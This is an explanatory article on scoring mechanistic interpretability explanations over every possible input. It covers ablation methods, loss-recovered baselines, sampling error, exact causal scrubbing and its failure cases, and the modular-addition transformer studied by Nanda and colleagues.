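# Scoring mechanistic explanations of neural networks on every possible input

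## What it means to score an explanation on every input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A mechanistic explanation, which is what this research produces, is a claim about which parts of a network compute what and how they combine to give the output.

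Such a claim can be wrong, or right about only part of the network. Researchers therefore test it by altering the network in ways that should not hurt performance if the explanation is correct, then measuring how much performance remains. They nearly always use a sample of inputs, because the input space, the set of all inputs the task allows, is far too large to run in full. A few small tasks allow exhaustive evaluation, in which researchers run the original or altered network on every possible input, so the score has no sampling error.

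### A small network and an explanation of it

One of these tasks is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. The sum of 60 and 70 is 17, because 130 runs past 113 by 17. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do this on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on all the rest. Such a network turns its inputs into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step in between (here, one that replaces negative numbers with zero). The intermediate numbers are its activations. The multipliers are its weights, which start out random and are adjusted little by little during training until the outputs match the right answers.

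For each pair, the network outputs 113 numbers called logits, one per possible answer. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability of each answer. The network's answer is the one with the largest logit. The loss on an input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. The loss is ln 113, about 4.73, when the probability is spread evenly over all 113 answers, and about 0.01 when the correct answer gets 99%. On the pairs left out of training, this network had an average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

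Nanda and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. The first layer of the network maps the input numbers a and b to rotations about a circle, and the middle layers compose the two rotations, which adds their angles. The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. The logit for c is roughly a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the speed of rotation. Each term peaks when c is the correct sum. The network uses five speeds, and the five terms reinforce one another only at the correct sum.

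A mechanistic explanation has two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where". Checking outputs cannot test the "where". Every correct method of adding modulo 113, for example, gives the same sums whichever weights carry it out, so a test of the explanation has to intervene inside the network.

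### Ablation

The usual way to interfere with a network is ablation, which means replacing some of its internal values to see what they contribute. Li and Janson give compact definitions of the common versions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Let A(x) be a component's value on input x.

- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over the inputs.
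- Resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), the component's value on another input x′ drawn at random.

Suppose a component takes the value 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. Zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 5, values the component never normally produces. Resample ablation sets it to 4 or 6, which the rest of the network normally receives, but about half the time this will be the wrong value for the input.

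Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that swaps in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not matter. It relies on resampling for reasons of this kind, and its appendix adds a subtler one. A network might have a backup part that takes over whenever a main part goes silent. Fixing the main part at a constant silences it, so the backup takes over, performance holds up, and the main part looks idle when it is not. A resampled value keeps the main part active but wrong, so performance drops.

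Li and Janson see a problem with resampling too. Any replacement deletes information about the input, but it may also insert misleading information, so that later layers process x as if it were x′. They call this effect spoofing. To measure the effect of deletion alone, they replace the component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss only 11% as much as zero ablation did, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. By their reasoning, most of the harm that the standard methods measure comes from the replacement value, not from losing what the component contributed.

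The parts named in an explanation are necessary if performance collapses when researchers ablate them, and sufficient if performance survives when researchers ablate everything else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a circuit (a subset of a network's parts said to produce a given behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

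### Loss recovered

Researchers measure the loss with the explanation imposed by ablating everything outside the explanation. They judge this loss by placing it on a scale between the loss of the untouched network and a baseline that represents explaining nothing.

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation imposed) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

If the baseline loss is 4.73, the original loss is practically zero and the loss with the explanation imposed is 0.47, the explanation recovers about 90%. This figure can exceed 100% if the altered network has a lower loss than the original, and it falls below zero if the altered network has a higher loss than the baseline. Redwood Research warned in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* that the number is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

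The percentage of loss an explanation recovers depends heavily on the baseline. Barez and colleagues use the loss of a network whose relevant activations have been removed by zero ablation, mean ablation or noise. Redwood Research instead shuffled the correct labels among the network's outputs. This gives a higher loss than an uninformed but cautious guess, because the network is confident in answers that no longer match the labels. The addition network, for example, has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gives each wrong answer a probability of around two in a billion if the wrong answers share the remainder evenly. Shuffling the labels would then raise its loss to about 20, while spreading the probability equally over all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. An explanation with a loss of 5 would recover 75% against the shuffled baseline but −6% against the even guess, because its loss is higher than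 4.73.

### From a sample to the whole input space

Each loss in the formula is an average over inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers studying language models want the average over a whole distribution of inputs but cannot compute it, so they use the average over a finite dataset instead. The difference between the two averages is sampling error, and according to Méloux and colleagues, researchers seldom report how large it might be.

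Sampling error can be large enough to change a conclusion about a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured it for test sets of 200 prompts in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. For each test set, they drew two random resamples, scored the same circuit on both, and recorded the difference, repeating this 2,000 times. They then found the difference that only 5% of draws exceeded. Across 49 test sets, this threshold ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. Two circuits whose scores differ by five points on a test set of this size may well be equally good.

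Statistics gives the general pattern. For a random sample of n inputs, without repeats, from a space of N, the standard error of the average is

(σ ÷ √n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

where σ is the spread of the scores on individual inputs. At first the error shrinks slowly, and halving it takes four times as many inputs. The second factor hardly matters until the sample covers a good part of the space, and at n = N it brings the error to zero. An exact score is the score at that point: an average over the whole input space.

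Scoring an explanation on every input takes more work for some tasks than for others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues, in their study of whether explanations are unique, trained tiny networks on exclusive or, which takes two binary digits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used products of permutations, where the input is two rearrangements of five objects and the answer is the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

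| Task | Choices that make up one input | Size of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 × 113 | 12,769 |
| Products of permutations of five objects | 120 × 120 | 14,400 |
| Largest of four numbers | 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 | 16,777,216 |

Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length for which running every input was feasible. A fifth number would have raised the count of possible inputs to more than a billion. Running every input is infeasible for language, because ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences, most of them nonsense.

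Ablation adds to the computation required. An exact mean ablation first needs the component's average over the entire input space. An exact resample ablation depends on both the original input and the input that supplies the replacement value, so it has to average over every ordered pair of inputs, which is 16 pairs for exclusive or and about 163 million for addition modulo 113. A study that runs every input but draws the replacement values at random removes only part of its sampling error.

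### Twelve failures in 12,769

Sampling error is at its most misleading when failures are rare. Suppose an explanation of the addition network is right on all but 12 of the 12,769 pairs, and a researcher tests it on 500 pairs chosen at random. Each failing pair has a chance of 500 in 12,769 of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample misses all twelve is about

(1 − 500/12,769)¹² ≈ 0.62

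The explanation gets a perfect score in 62% of such tests. With 3,000 pairs, almost a quarter of the space, the probability of a perfect score is still about 4%.

Turned round, the same reasoning gives a rule for reading a clean test. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which a clean run still has a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

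upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of more than about thirty, this is close to 3/n. After 500 clean draws the bound is 0.6%, which allows up to 76 failing pairs in the addition task. After 3,000 it is 0.1%, or about 12 pairs. In the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the same 0.1% is about 16,700 sequences. The rule assumes that an input can be drawn more than once. Sampling without repeats does slightly better, so 3,000 pairs would miss all 12 failures 4% of the time instead of 6%. Ruling out even a single failure with 95% confidence requires checking 12,131 of the 12,769 pairs, and checking the remaining 638 would then take little extra work.

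Gaps of this size occur in practice. Gross and colleagues explain their networks as finding the largest number and copying it to the output. They inspected the weights and found that the copying was reliable only for numbers above about 6. Of the 16.8 million possible sequences, 2,401 contain only numbers from 0 to 6, so a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them about 65% of the time.

Running every input guarantees that the average includes the twelve failures, but the average can still hide them. If each failing pair has a loss of 5, the mean loss rises from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0047, a factor of nearly 20,000. Loss recovered, with uniform guessing as the baseline, drops only from 100% to 99.9%, which a reader who sees just the percentage will take for rounding. An exhaustive run also produces a result for each input, and these results show which pairs fail and whether they have something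 in common.

### Choices that remain

Scoring an explanation on every input removes only sampling error. Someone still has to choose the ablation, the metric, the baseline and how to weight the inputs, and the cases below test each of these choices.

Changing the ablation can reverse the order of two explanations. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took published circuits from language models and exchanged some of their parts to make rivals of equal size. They then counted how often the standard score preferred the rival that reproduced the model's answers less well on fresh prompts. In a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year, this happened in 4.4% of comparisons between rivals under resample ablation and in 53.4% under zero ablation. The circuits and prompts were the same in both cases, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.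 The comparison favours resampling, however, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit reproduced the answers better. Zero ablation also did better than mean ablation when they compared the published circuit for the two-names task with its rivals. The score preferred the circuit that reproduced the answers less well in 33.9% of those pairs under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.

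The replacement value is one of several settings. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six, including whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, and whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some. Earlier studies of different circuits combined these settings differently, so their scores would be hard to compare even without sampling.

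The choice of metric and whether it is averaged over inputs determine what counts as a failure. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. If an explanation gives the correct answer the largest logit on every input, but with a probability of 0.4, its accuracy is 100% and its loss is 0.92. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes circuits that are faithful on average but very unfaithful on individual inputs. It attributes most of the poor individual scores to fluctuations in the measure itself rather than to missing parts, so a poor score on one input is a reason to look closer but does not refute the explanation by itself.

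On one test set in the study by Rai and colleagues, the baseline failed because the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the intact one. Their faithfulness score has the same form as loss recovered, so its denominator was close to zero, and the estimated sampling error was about 122 percentage points. Scoring every input would remove the sampling error, but the denominator would still be close to zero.

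Weighting is the easiest choice to overlook. An average over the whole input space gives every input equal weight, which can skew the score. Among all sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, the largest number is 48 or more in 68% of them, so an explanation that holds only for those sequences still scores well. In addition modulo 113, every answer gets equal weight because each belongs to exactly 113 pairs. But the full average combines the 30% of pairs the network trained on, where it could have memorised the answers, with the 70% on which it had to generalise.

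## Causal scrubbing without sampling

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, tests whether the parts of a network named in an explanation compute what the explanation attributes to them. Ablating everything outside the explanation cannot test this, because it leaves those parts unchanged. Causal scrubbing swaps activations both inside and outside the explanation. In the formal restatement in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), it intervenes on every connection in the network. Barez and colleagues still list it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. Because each run of the scrubbed network mixes several inputs, an exact score has to average over combinations of inputs.

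### The hypothesis and the swaps it allows

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis, meaning an explanation precise enough for a program to test. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, build it from three objects:

- a graph of the network's computation, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one calculation to the next, with the loss as the last node;
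- an interpretation graph, usually much smaller, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand;
- a mapping that pairs each node of the interpretation with one node of the network, so that every arrow in the interpretation has a matching arrow in the network.

Network nodes without a partner are unimportant under the hypothesis. The mapping pairs nodes but does not specify which activation stands for which feature value. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable at the paired node, which is a weaker test than checking a full translation.

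In the worked example, an input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of these numbers passed. Part C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis neither its output nor the third number matters.

This hypothesis allows two kinds of swap. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher may replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher may also replace anything unimportant under the hypothesis with its value on any input. The unimportant parts are C and the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.

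### Choosing the replacements

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. Its label is the one that will count for the loss.
2. For each important part that feeds into the current node, draw a new input with the same value of that part's feature as the reference.
3. For all the unimportant parts that feed into the current node, draw one unrestricted random input and take their activations from it.
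4. Move to each important part in turn and repeat steps 2 and 3, with the newly drawn input as the reference.
5. On reaching the network's input, stop, run the network forwards on the mixture and record the loss.

The average of the recorded losses is the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is right, it should equal the network's ordinary loss.

The change of reference in step 4 makes the test severe. Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), whose first two numbers both pass the check. The draw for D needs only one of them to be above 3, so it might produce (1, 9, 2). A then has to match (1, 9, 2), whose first number fails. A might receive its first number from (2, 0, 8), and B its second number from (4, 7, 7). A's activation now means "no", although it meant "yes" on the original input. Only the result at D has to stay the same. The full run combines six inputs: one for the label, two for A, two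 for B and one for C.

The choice in step 3 of which unimportant parts share a random input can decide the result. In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues use one random input for all the unimportant parts feeding into the same node, but they accept that other groupings are reasonable and amount to different hypotheses. For example, suppose a network reads two bits, x1 and x2, and has to output x1. It computes x1 + R − S, where R and S are both copies of x2, so they always cancel and the squared loss is zero. Suppose the hypothesis is that R and S are unimportant. If they share a random input, they still cancel, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. If each gets its own random input, they differ half the time, and the average loss rises to 0.5. This equals the loss with shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers 0%, and neither percentage contains any sampling error.

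### Why the exact score runs over combinations

Redwood's program estimates the scrubbed loss by repeating the procedure many times. Chan and colleagues also write down the quantity that it estimates. They unfold the network's graph into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. With n copies,

scrubbed loss = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ) × loss(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over every combination of n inputs and P is the probability that the procedure produces that combination. Combinations that break the hypothesis have probability zero. They prove that each node of the interpretation still receives feature values in their usual proportions and pairings. Among all distributions with that property, P has the highest entropy, so it mixes the inputs as thoroughly as the hypothesis allows.

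Addition modulo 113 has N = 12,769 possible inputs. Testing whether one part is irrelevant amounts to an exact resample ablation, with N² = 163,047,361 combinations. Two independent replacements raise the count to N³, or about 2.1 × 10¹².

A more specific hypothesis can leave fewer candidates for a given replacement. If the replacement must have the same sum as the original, there are 113 candidates instead of 12,769. If it must match both numbers, the only candidate is the original pair, so the test checks nothing. *Causal scrubbing* lists among the method's limitations that nothing can be swapped when no other input shares the property named in a hypothesis. In the extreme case, the hypothesis that everything matters recovers 100% of the loss because it allows no swaps. A researcher who has every possible input can count the candidates and report the number next to the score.

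### Making the calculation smaller

Several shortcuts reduce the computation while keeping the result exact. The simplest is to enumerate distinct values instead of inputs. If the replaced branch of the addition network depends only on the second number, it has 113 possible values, each produced by 113 pairs. Combining these values with the 12,769 original pairs takes 113³ = 1,442,897 runs, compared with 163 million if every replacement pair is treated as different. If some values occurred more often than others, each would need to be weighted by its frequency.

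The reference input allows a similar reduction, because the scrubbed network never runs on it. It supplies only the label and the feature values that the replacements must match. Suppose that under some hypothesis one branch must receive a pair with the correct sum and everything else receives a random pair. Listing the reference, matching pair and random pair separately gives about 18 billion combinations (12,769 × 113 × 12,769). But the matching pair fixes the sum and therefore the label, so it is enough to list the 163 million combinations of the two pairs that enter the network.

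Caching reduces the computation needed for each combination. A researcher can run each branch once on every input and store the results. If a branch produces 128 numbers per input, storing its results for all 12,769 pairs takes about 1.6 million numbers. Each combination then requires running only the layers after the branches meet.

Linearity can remove the combinations altogether. Suppose the output is u + v, where u comes from the original input, v comes from an independent replacement, and y is the label of the original. For squared loss,

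average of (u − y + v)² = average of (u − y)² + 2 × average of (u − y) × average of v + average of v²

Each average on the right is over single inputs, so roughly 2N evaluations replace N². Only part of the addition network's logarithmic loss can be computed this way. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct logit. If the branches add directly into the logits, single-input averages are enough for the correct logit, but the logarithm term still requires every combination of inputs.

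The shuffled-label baseline takes little compute for this task. Each of the 113 answers is equally common, so a researcher can run the network once on each pair and average its loss over all 113 labels.

None of this helps much when the interpretation graph has many branches. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that causal scrubbing is impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, even with sampling, because the number of paths grows exponentially and each path needs part of a run of the network. Its search method avoids this problem by considering only hypotheses in which a path either matters or does not. With an exact score, the number of combinations also rises with every extra copy of the input.

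No published study appears to have scrubbed a network over every permitted combination of inputs, even for small tasks where this would be easy. Published scores come from random draws. In one case, described below, researchers drew 10,000 samples for a task with only eight permitted combinations.

### A false hypothesis with a perfect exact score

A network with two input bits is small enough to scrub by hand. The label is x1, and the network outputs x1 + (x2 − ½), so its output is always ½ too high or ½ too low. The hypothesis that x2 has no effect on the output is plainly false. To test it, causal scrubbing keeps x1 and replaces x2 with an independent random bit, which gives eight equally likely draws.

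| x1 (also the label) | x2 | Replacement for x2 | Original output | Scrubbed output | Original loss | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
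| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The original and scrubbed losses are both 0.25. For the baseline, shuffling the labels pairs each output with an independent x1, which raises the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.75. Loss recovered is therefore (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25), or 100%, even though the output changes in four of the eight draws.

### Tests on graphs with known answers

A team outside Redwood, using Redwood's code and support, searched more systematically for such failures. They wrote small synthetic programs to use instead of trained networks, so they knew the correct explanation in advance and could check whether causal scrubbing scored it above incorrect ones.

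In the basic test, the team scrubbed a program that added four digits from 0 to 9 in a fixed order. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as expected, because the program adds those two together first. Other orders had higher losses, and the loss rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong.

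The team estimated the shuffled baseline for this test at 68.2 by resampling 10,000 times, which is also the number of possible inputs to the task. The exact value is 66, so the estimate was about 3% too high. The mean squared difference between two independent sums is twice the variance of one sum, and each of the four digits contributes 8.25 to that variance.

False hypotheses passed when the program made errors. In one example, the task was exclusive or, but the program returned the first bit and was wrong half the time. The hypothesis was that only the second bit mattered. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which lowers the error on some inputs and raises it on others. The average absolute error stays at 0.5, so the team counted the hypothesis as recovering the full loss. Strictly, the percentage is undefined here, because shuffling the labels also gives 0.5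 and the formula divides zero by zero.

Another of their examples avoids that problem. The program adds three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, then wrongly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the final number does not matter. When scrubbing replaces 1 with −1, the change offsets the mistake and the error falls to 0. When it replaces −1 with 1, the error grows to 4. Each replacement happens in a quarter of the draws, and the number stays the same in the other half. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 when the labels are shuffled, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

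The team called this effect "cancellation". It is more likely when the network performs badly, because a network with no loss has no errors for a swap to repair. They recommended caution with networks that generalise poorly, and advised looking at the loss on individual inputs as well as the average.

### How far the proposed remedies go

Redwood's researchers discussed these results with the team online. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to describe it as a way to derive one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then check. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis can still be wrong when the prediction holds.

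He also suggested a stricter version, in which a researcher takes all the swaps that a hypothesis implies are harmless and chooses the ones that make it look worst, instead of drawing them at random. Another participant proposed choosing the single most damaging value each time, which is close to the worst-case ablation used for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. The outside team expected such a measure to catch their examples, but added that a maximum would be less smooth than an average and would give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

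All of these measures can be worked out exactly for the examples above.

| Measure | Exclusive or, first bit returned | Sum with an error of 2 | Two-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, original and scrubbed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Change in expected loss on each input | 0.5 up or down | 1 up or down | 0 |
| Average loss under the most damaging permitted swaps | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
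| Share of draws in which the output changes | half | half | half |

Individual losses and damaging swaps both expose the outside team's false hypotheses, but not the false hypothesis about the two-bit network. In that network, both values of x2 are equally far from the label, so every permitted swap gives a loss of 0.25, and the change is visible only when the outputs themselves are compared.

Shlegeris argued against comparing outputs because researchers often want to explain one number, such as a network's low average loss. Some of a network's behaviour is noise that changes individual outputs without affecting that average, and comparing outputs would penalise an explanation for leaving the noise out. *Causal scrubbing* makes the more extreme point that matching the full distribution of outputs would require explaining even the behaviour of a network with random weights, which does nothing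 interesting.

The perfect score for the two-bit network is defensible by that standard, because the value of x2 on a particular input is irrelevant to why the loss is 0.25. But the hypothesis is false as an account of how the network computes its output. When researchers can run every combination, they can record both the loss and the change in output with little extra computation, and report which of the two their explanation accounts for.

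### Explanations that are too coarse

The outside team also demonstrated a failure that doesn't involve cancellation. They wrote a program that takes two digits from 1 to 9, computes their reciprocals and checks whether the first reciprocal is smaller. They then tested the false hypothesis that the program checks whether the first digit is larger. The two calculations always agree, so the scrubbed loss was zero. An exhaustive run over all 81 inputs would have given the same result.

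The hypothesis correctly describes what the program computes but does not specify how. Causal scrubbing accepts it because the method treats calculations as equivalent if they give the same result on every input. Shlegeris pointed out that whether scrubbing can distinguish between methods depends on the hypothesis's level of detail. If an interpretation graph breaks a sorting method into several steps and pairs each step with a part of the network, scrubbing should reject it when the network sorts in a different way. Any sorting method passes if the graph has only a single node for "sorts the list".

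In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) later proposed comparing the intermediate steps directly. They require an explanation to have as many steps as the chosen division of the network. After each step, they read features from the activations and check them against the features that the explanation predicts. They also convert the predicted features back into activations and check that the network's final answer stays the same. They run both checks on each step separately and, because small errors can accumulate, on all the steps up to a given point. If an analyst divided the reciprocal program into "take reciprocals" and "compare", the explanation would have to account for both.

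Each of these checks uses one input at a time, so an exact error rate would take about N runs per check, with no combinations to enumerate. Palumbo and colleagues estimated the rates from test data and gave confidence intervals, although one of their two case studies was modular addition, which has few enough inputs to test them all.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's demonstration used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random sequences, the transformer was 99.99% accurate, with a loss of 0.0003. There are about a trillion sequences of length 40 alone, so Redwood estimated each score from 2,000 scrubbed runs, sampling inputs from a set of 100,000 sequences.

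According to Redwood's explanation, the network scans the sequence from right to left and makes two checks. The count check tests whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon check tests whether every opening parenthesis is closed by a later one. The results reach the output through three attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the sequence. Two carry the result of the count check and one carries the result of the horizon check.

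This broad hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when Redwood added that the two counting heads also respond to whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. Redwood's researchers noted that they would not have realized from the original 88% that this detail was missing. An only roughly correct feature can still score well if it usually agrees with the feature the network uses.

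*Causal scrubbing* then made the hypothesis more specific by adding where the heads get their information. With all the details included, the score fell to 72%, and each run combined up to 51 different inputs, 42 of which went into the horizon head. That head responds to a failure at any position, so one badly matched replacement out of dozens can make the whole sequence look unbalanced. Under an early version of the position-by-position hypothesis, the average loss on balanced sequences was 3.61.

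The percentages look worse once the baseline changes. Redwood measured them against shuffled labels, which gave a loss of 4.30. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a constant guess of 26% for every sequence has a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

The last column of the table recalculates each score with this constant guess as the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Loss ± standard error | Recovered, shuffled labels | Recovered, constant guess |
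|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads carry the two checks | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 9% |
| Counting heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 48% |
| Adds the inputs of the counting heads | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 8% |
| Adds the inputs of the horizon head instead | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | −19% |
| Adds both | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | −113% |

The most detailed hypothesis has more than twice the loss of a constant guess. One of Redwood's researchers acknowledged this in a comment and said the original post should have included the comparison. He still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network remains very confident and so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. He expected that rescaling its confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support him, since the scrubbed network was right on 82% of sequences, while always answering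 "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. A sceptical reader replied that scores worse than a constant guess need extensive justification before anyone else will care about them.

An exact calculation would not settle this disagreement. At 95% confidence, the sampling error in the 72% figure is only three or four points in either direction, and the loss stays far above 0.573 throughout that range. Changing the baseline, by contrast, moves the score by 185 points.

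A few months after *Causal scrubbing* was published, a Redwood researcher commented under it that he no longer knew what a given percentage of recovered loss meant. He would be inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but could not tell whether a lower score meant the explanation was mostly correct or useless. Shlegeris later said the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to stop working on the subject.

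Researchers have continued to find the test hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks whose circuits are unusually easy to read, but they were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and the published validation used mean ablation instead.

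## Addition modulo 113: ablations over all 12,769 input pairs

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the addition network mostly by ablation. Because the input space is small, they could compute the network's logits for every pair of numbers, remove parts of that complete table and check whether the remaining logits still gave the correct sums. They averaged the loss over all the pairs left out of training, which make up 70% of the input space. Most ablations left the loss so close to zero that loss recovered rounds to 100%, and several improved the network's performance.

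### The network

The network is a one-layer transformer. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and converts each symbol into a list of 128 numbers called an embedding. Four attention heads carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each of the 512 neurons in the middle layer then computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The output weights convert the neurons' activations into the 113 logits.

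Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 passes over 30% of the pairs, with weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be small. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs on the same task, a 30% share is 3,830 pairs, which leaves 8,939 for testing. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes but kept failing on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Nanda and colleagues explained the network in order to study it.

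### How the explanation adds two numbers

In the explanation, every number becomes an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that adding 1 to the input turns the angle by k/113 of a full circle. The network uses five values of k, its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth appears in the embedding, but the later layers hardly use it. For each key frequency, the network goes through the same steps:

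1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the middle layer multiply these and combine the products:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of this cosine over the five frequencies.

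Researchers disagree about exactly how the middle layer does the multiplying, and a later section compares two accounts of it.

For example, at k = 14, the number 60 maps to 49/113 of a turn and 70 maps to 76/113. Their sum is 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. The correct answer, 17, also maps to 12/113, so the cosine of the difference between the two angles is 1. The network does not need to subtract 113, because an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero.

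One frequency is not enough to separate the correct answer, 17, from 25, which lands at 11/113 of a turn and gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for 17. At k = 35, however, the two are almost half a turn apart, and the cosine for 25 is −0.990. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the cosines would add up to 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from inspecting the network without altering it. Nanda and colleagues approximated the map from neurons to logits with ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the map's size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activation. A sum of five cosine terms with fitted weights explained 95% of the variance across all 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million numbers.

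### Why the ablation needs every pair

The main ablation acts on the logits. For any one candidate c, the logits form a square table with a row for each a and a column for each b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of fixed wave patterns. There are 113 waves in a (one constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines) and the same number in b. Multiplying each wave in a by each wave in b gives 12,769 patterns, as many as there are cells in the table. If each pattern has length 1, its coefficient is

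coefficient = Σ logit(a, b) × pattern(a, b)

where the sum runs over all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues set some coefficients to zero, turned the remaining ones back into a table of logits and measured the loss.

A researcher with logits for only 500 pairs would have 500 known values and 12,769 unknown coefficients. They could use regression to estimate, with some sampling error, the few coefficients that matter under the explanation, but they could not determine what all the other patterns contribute.

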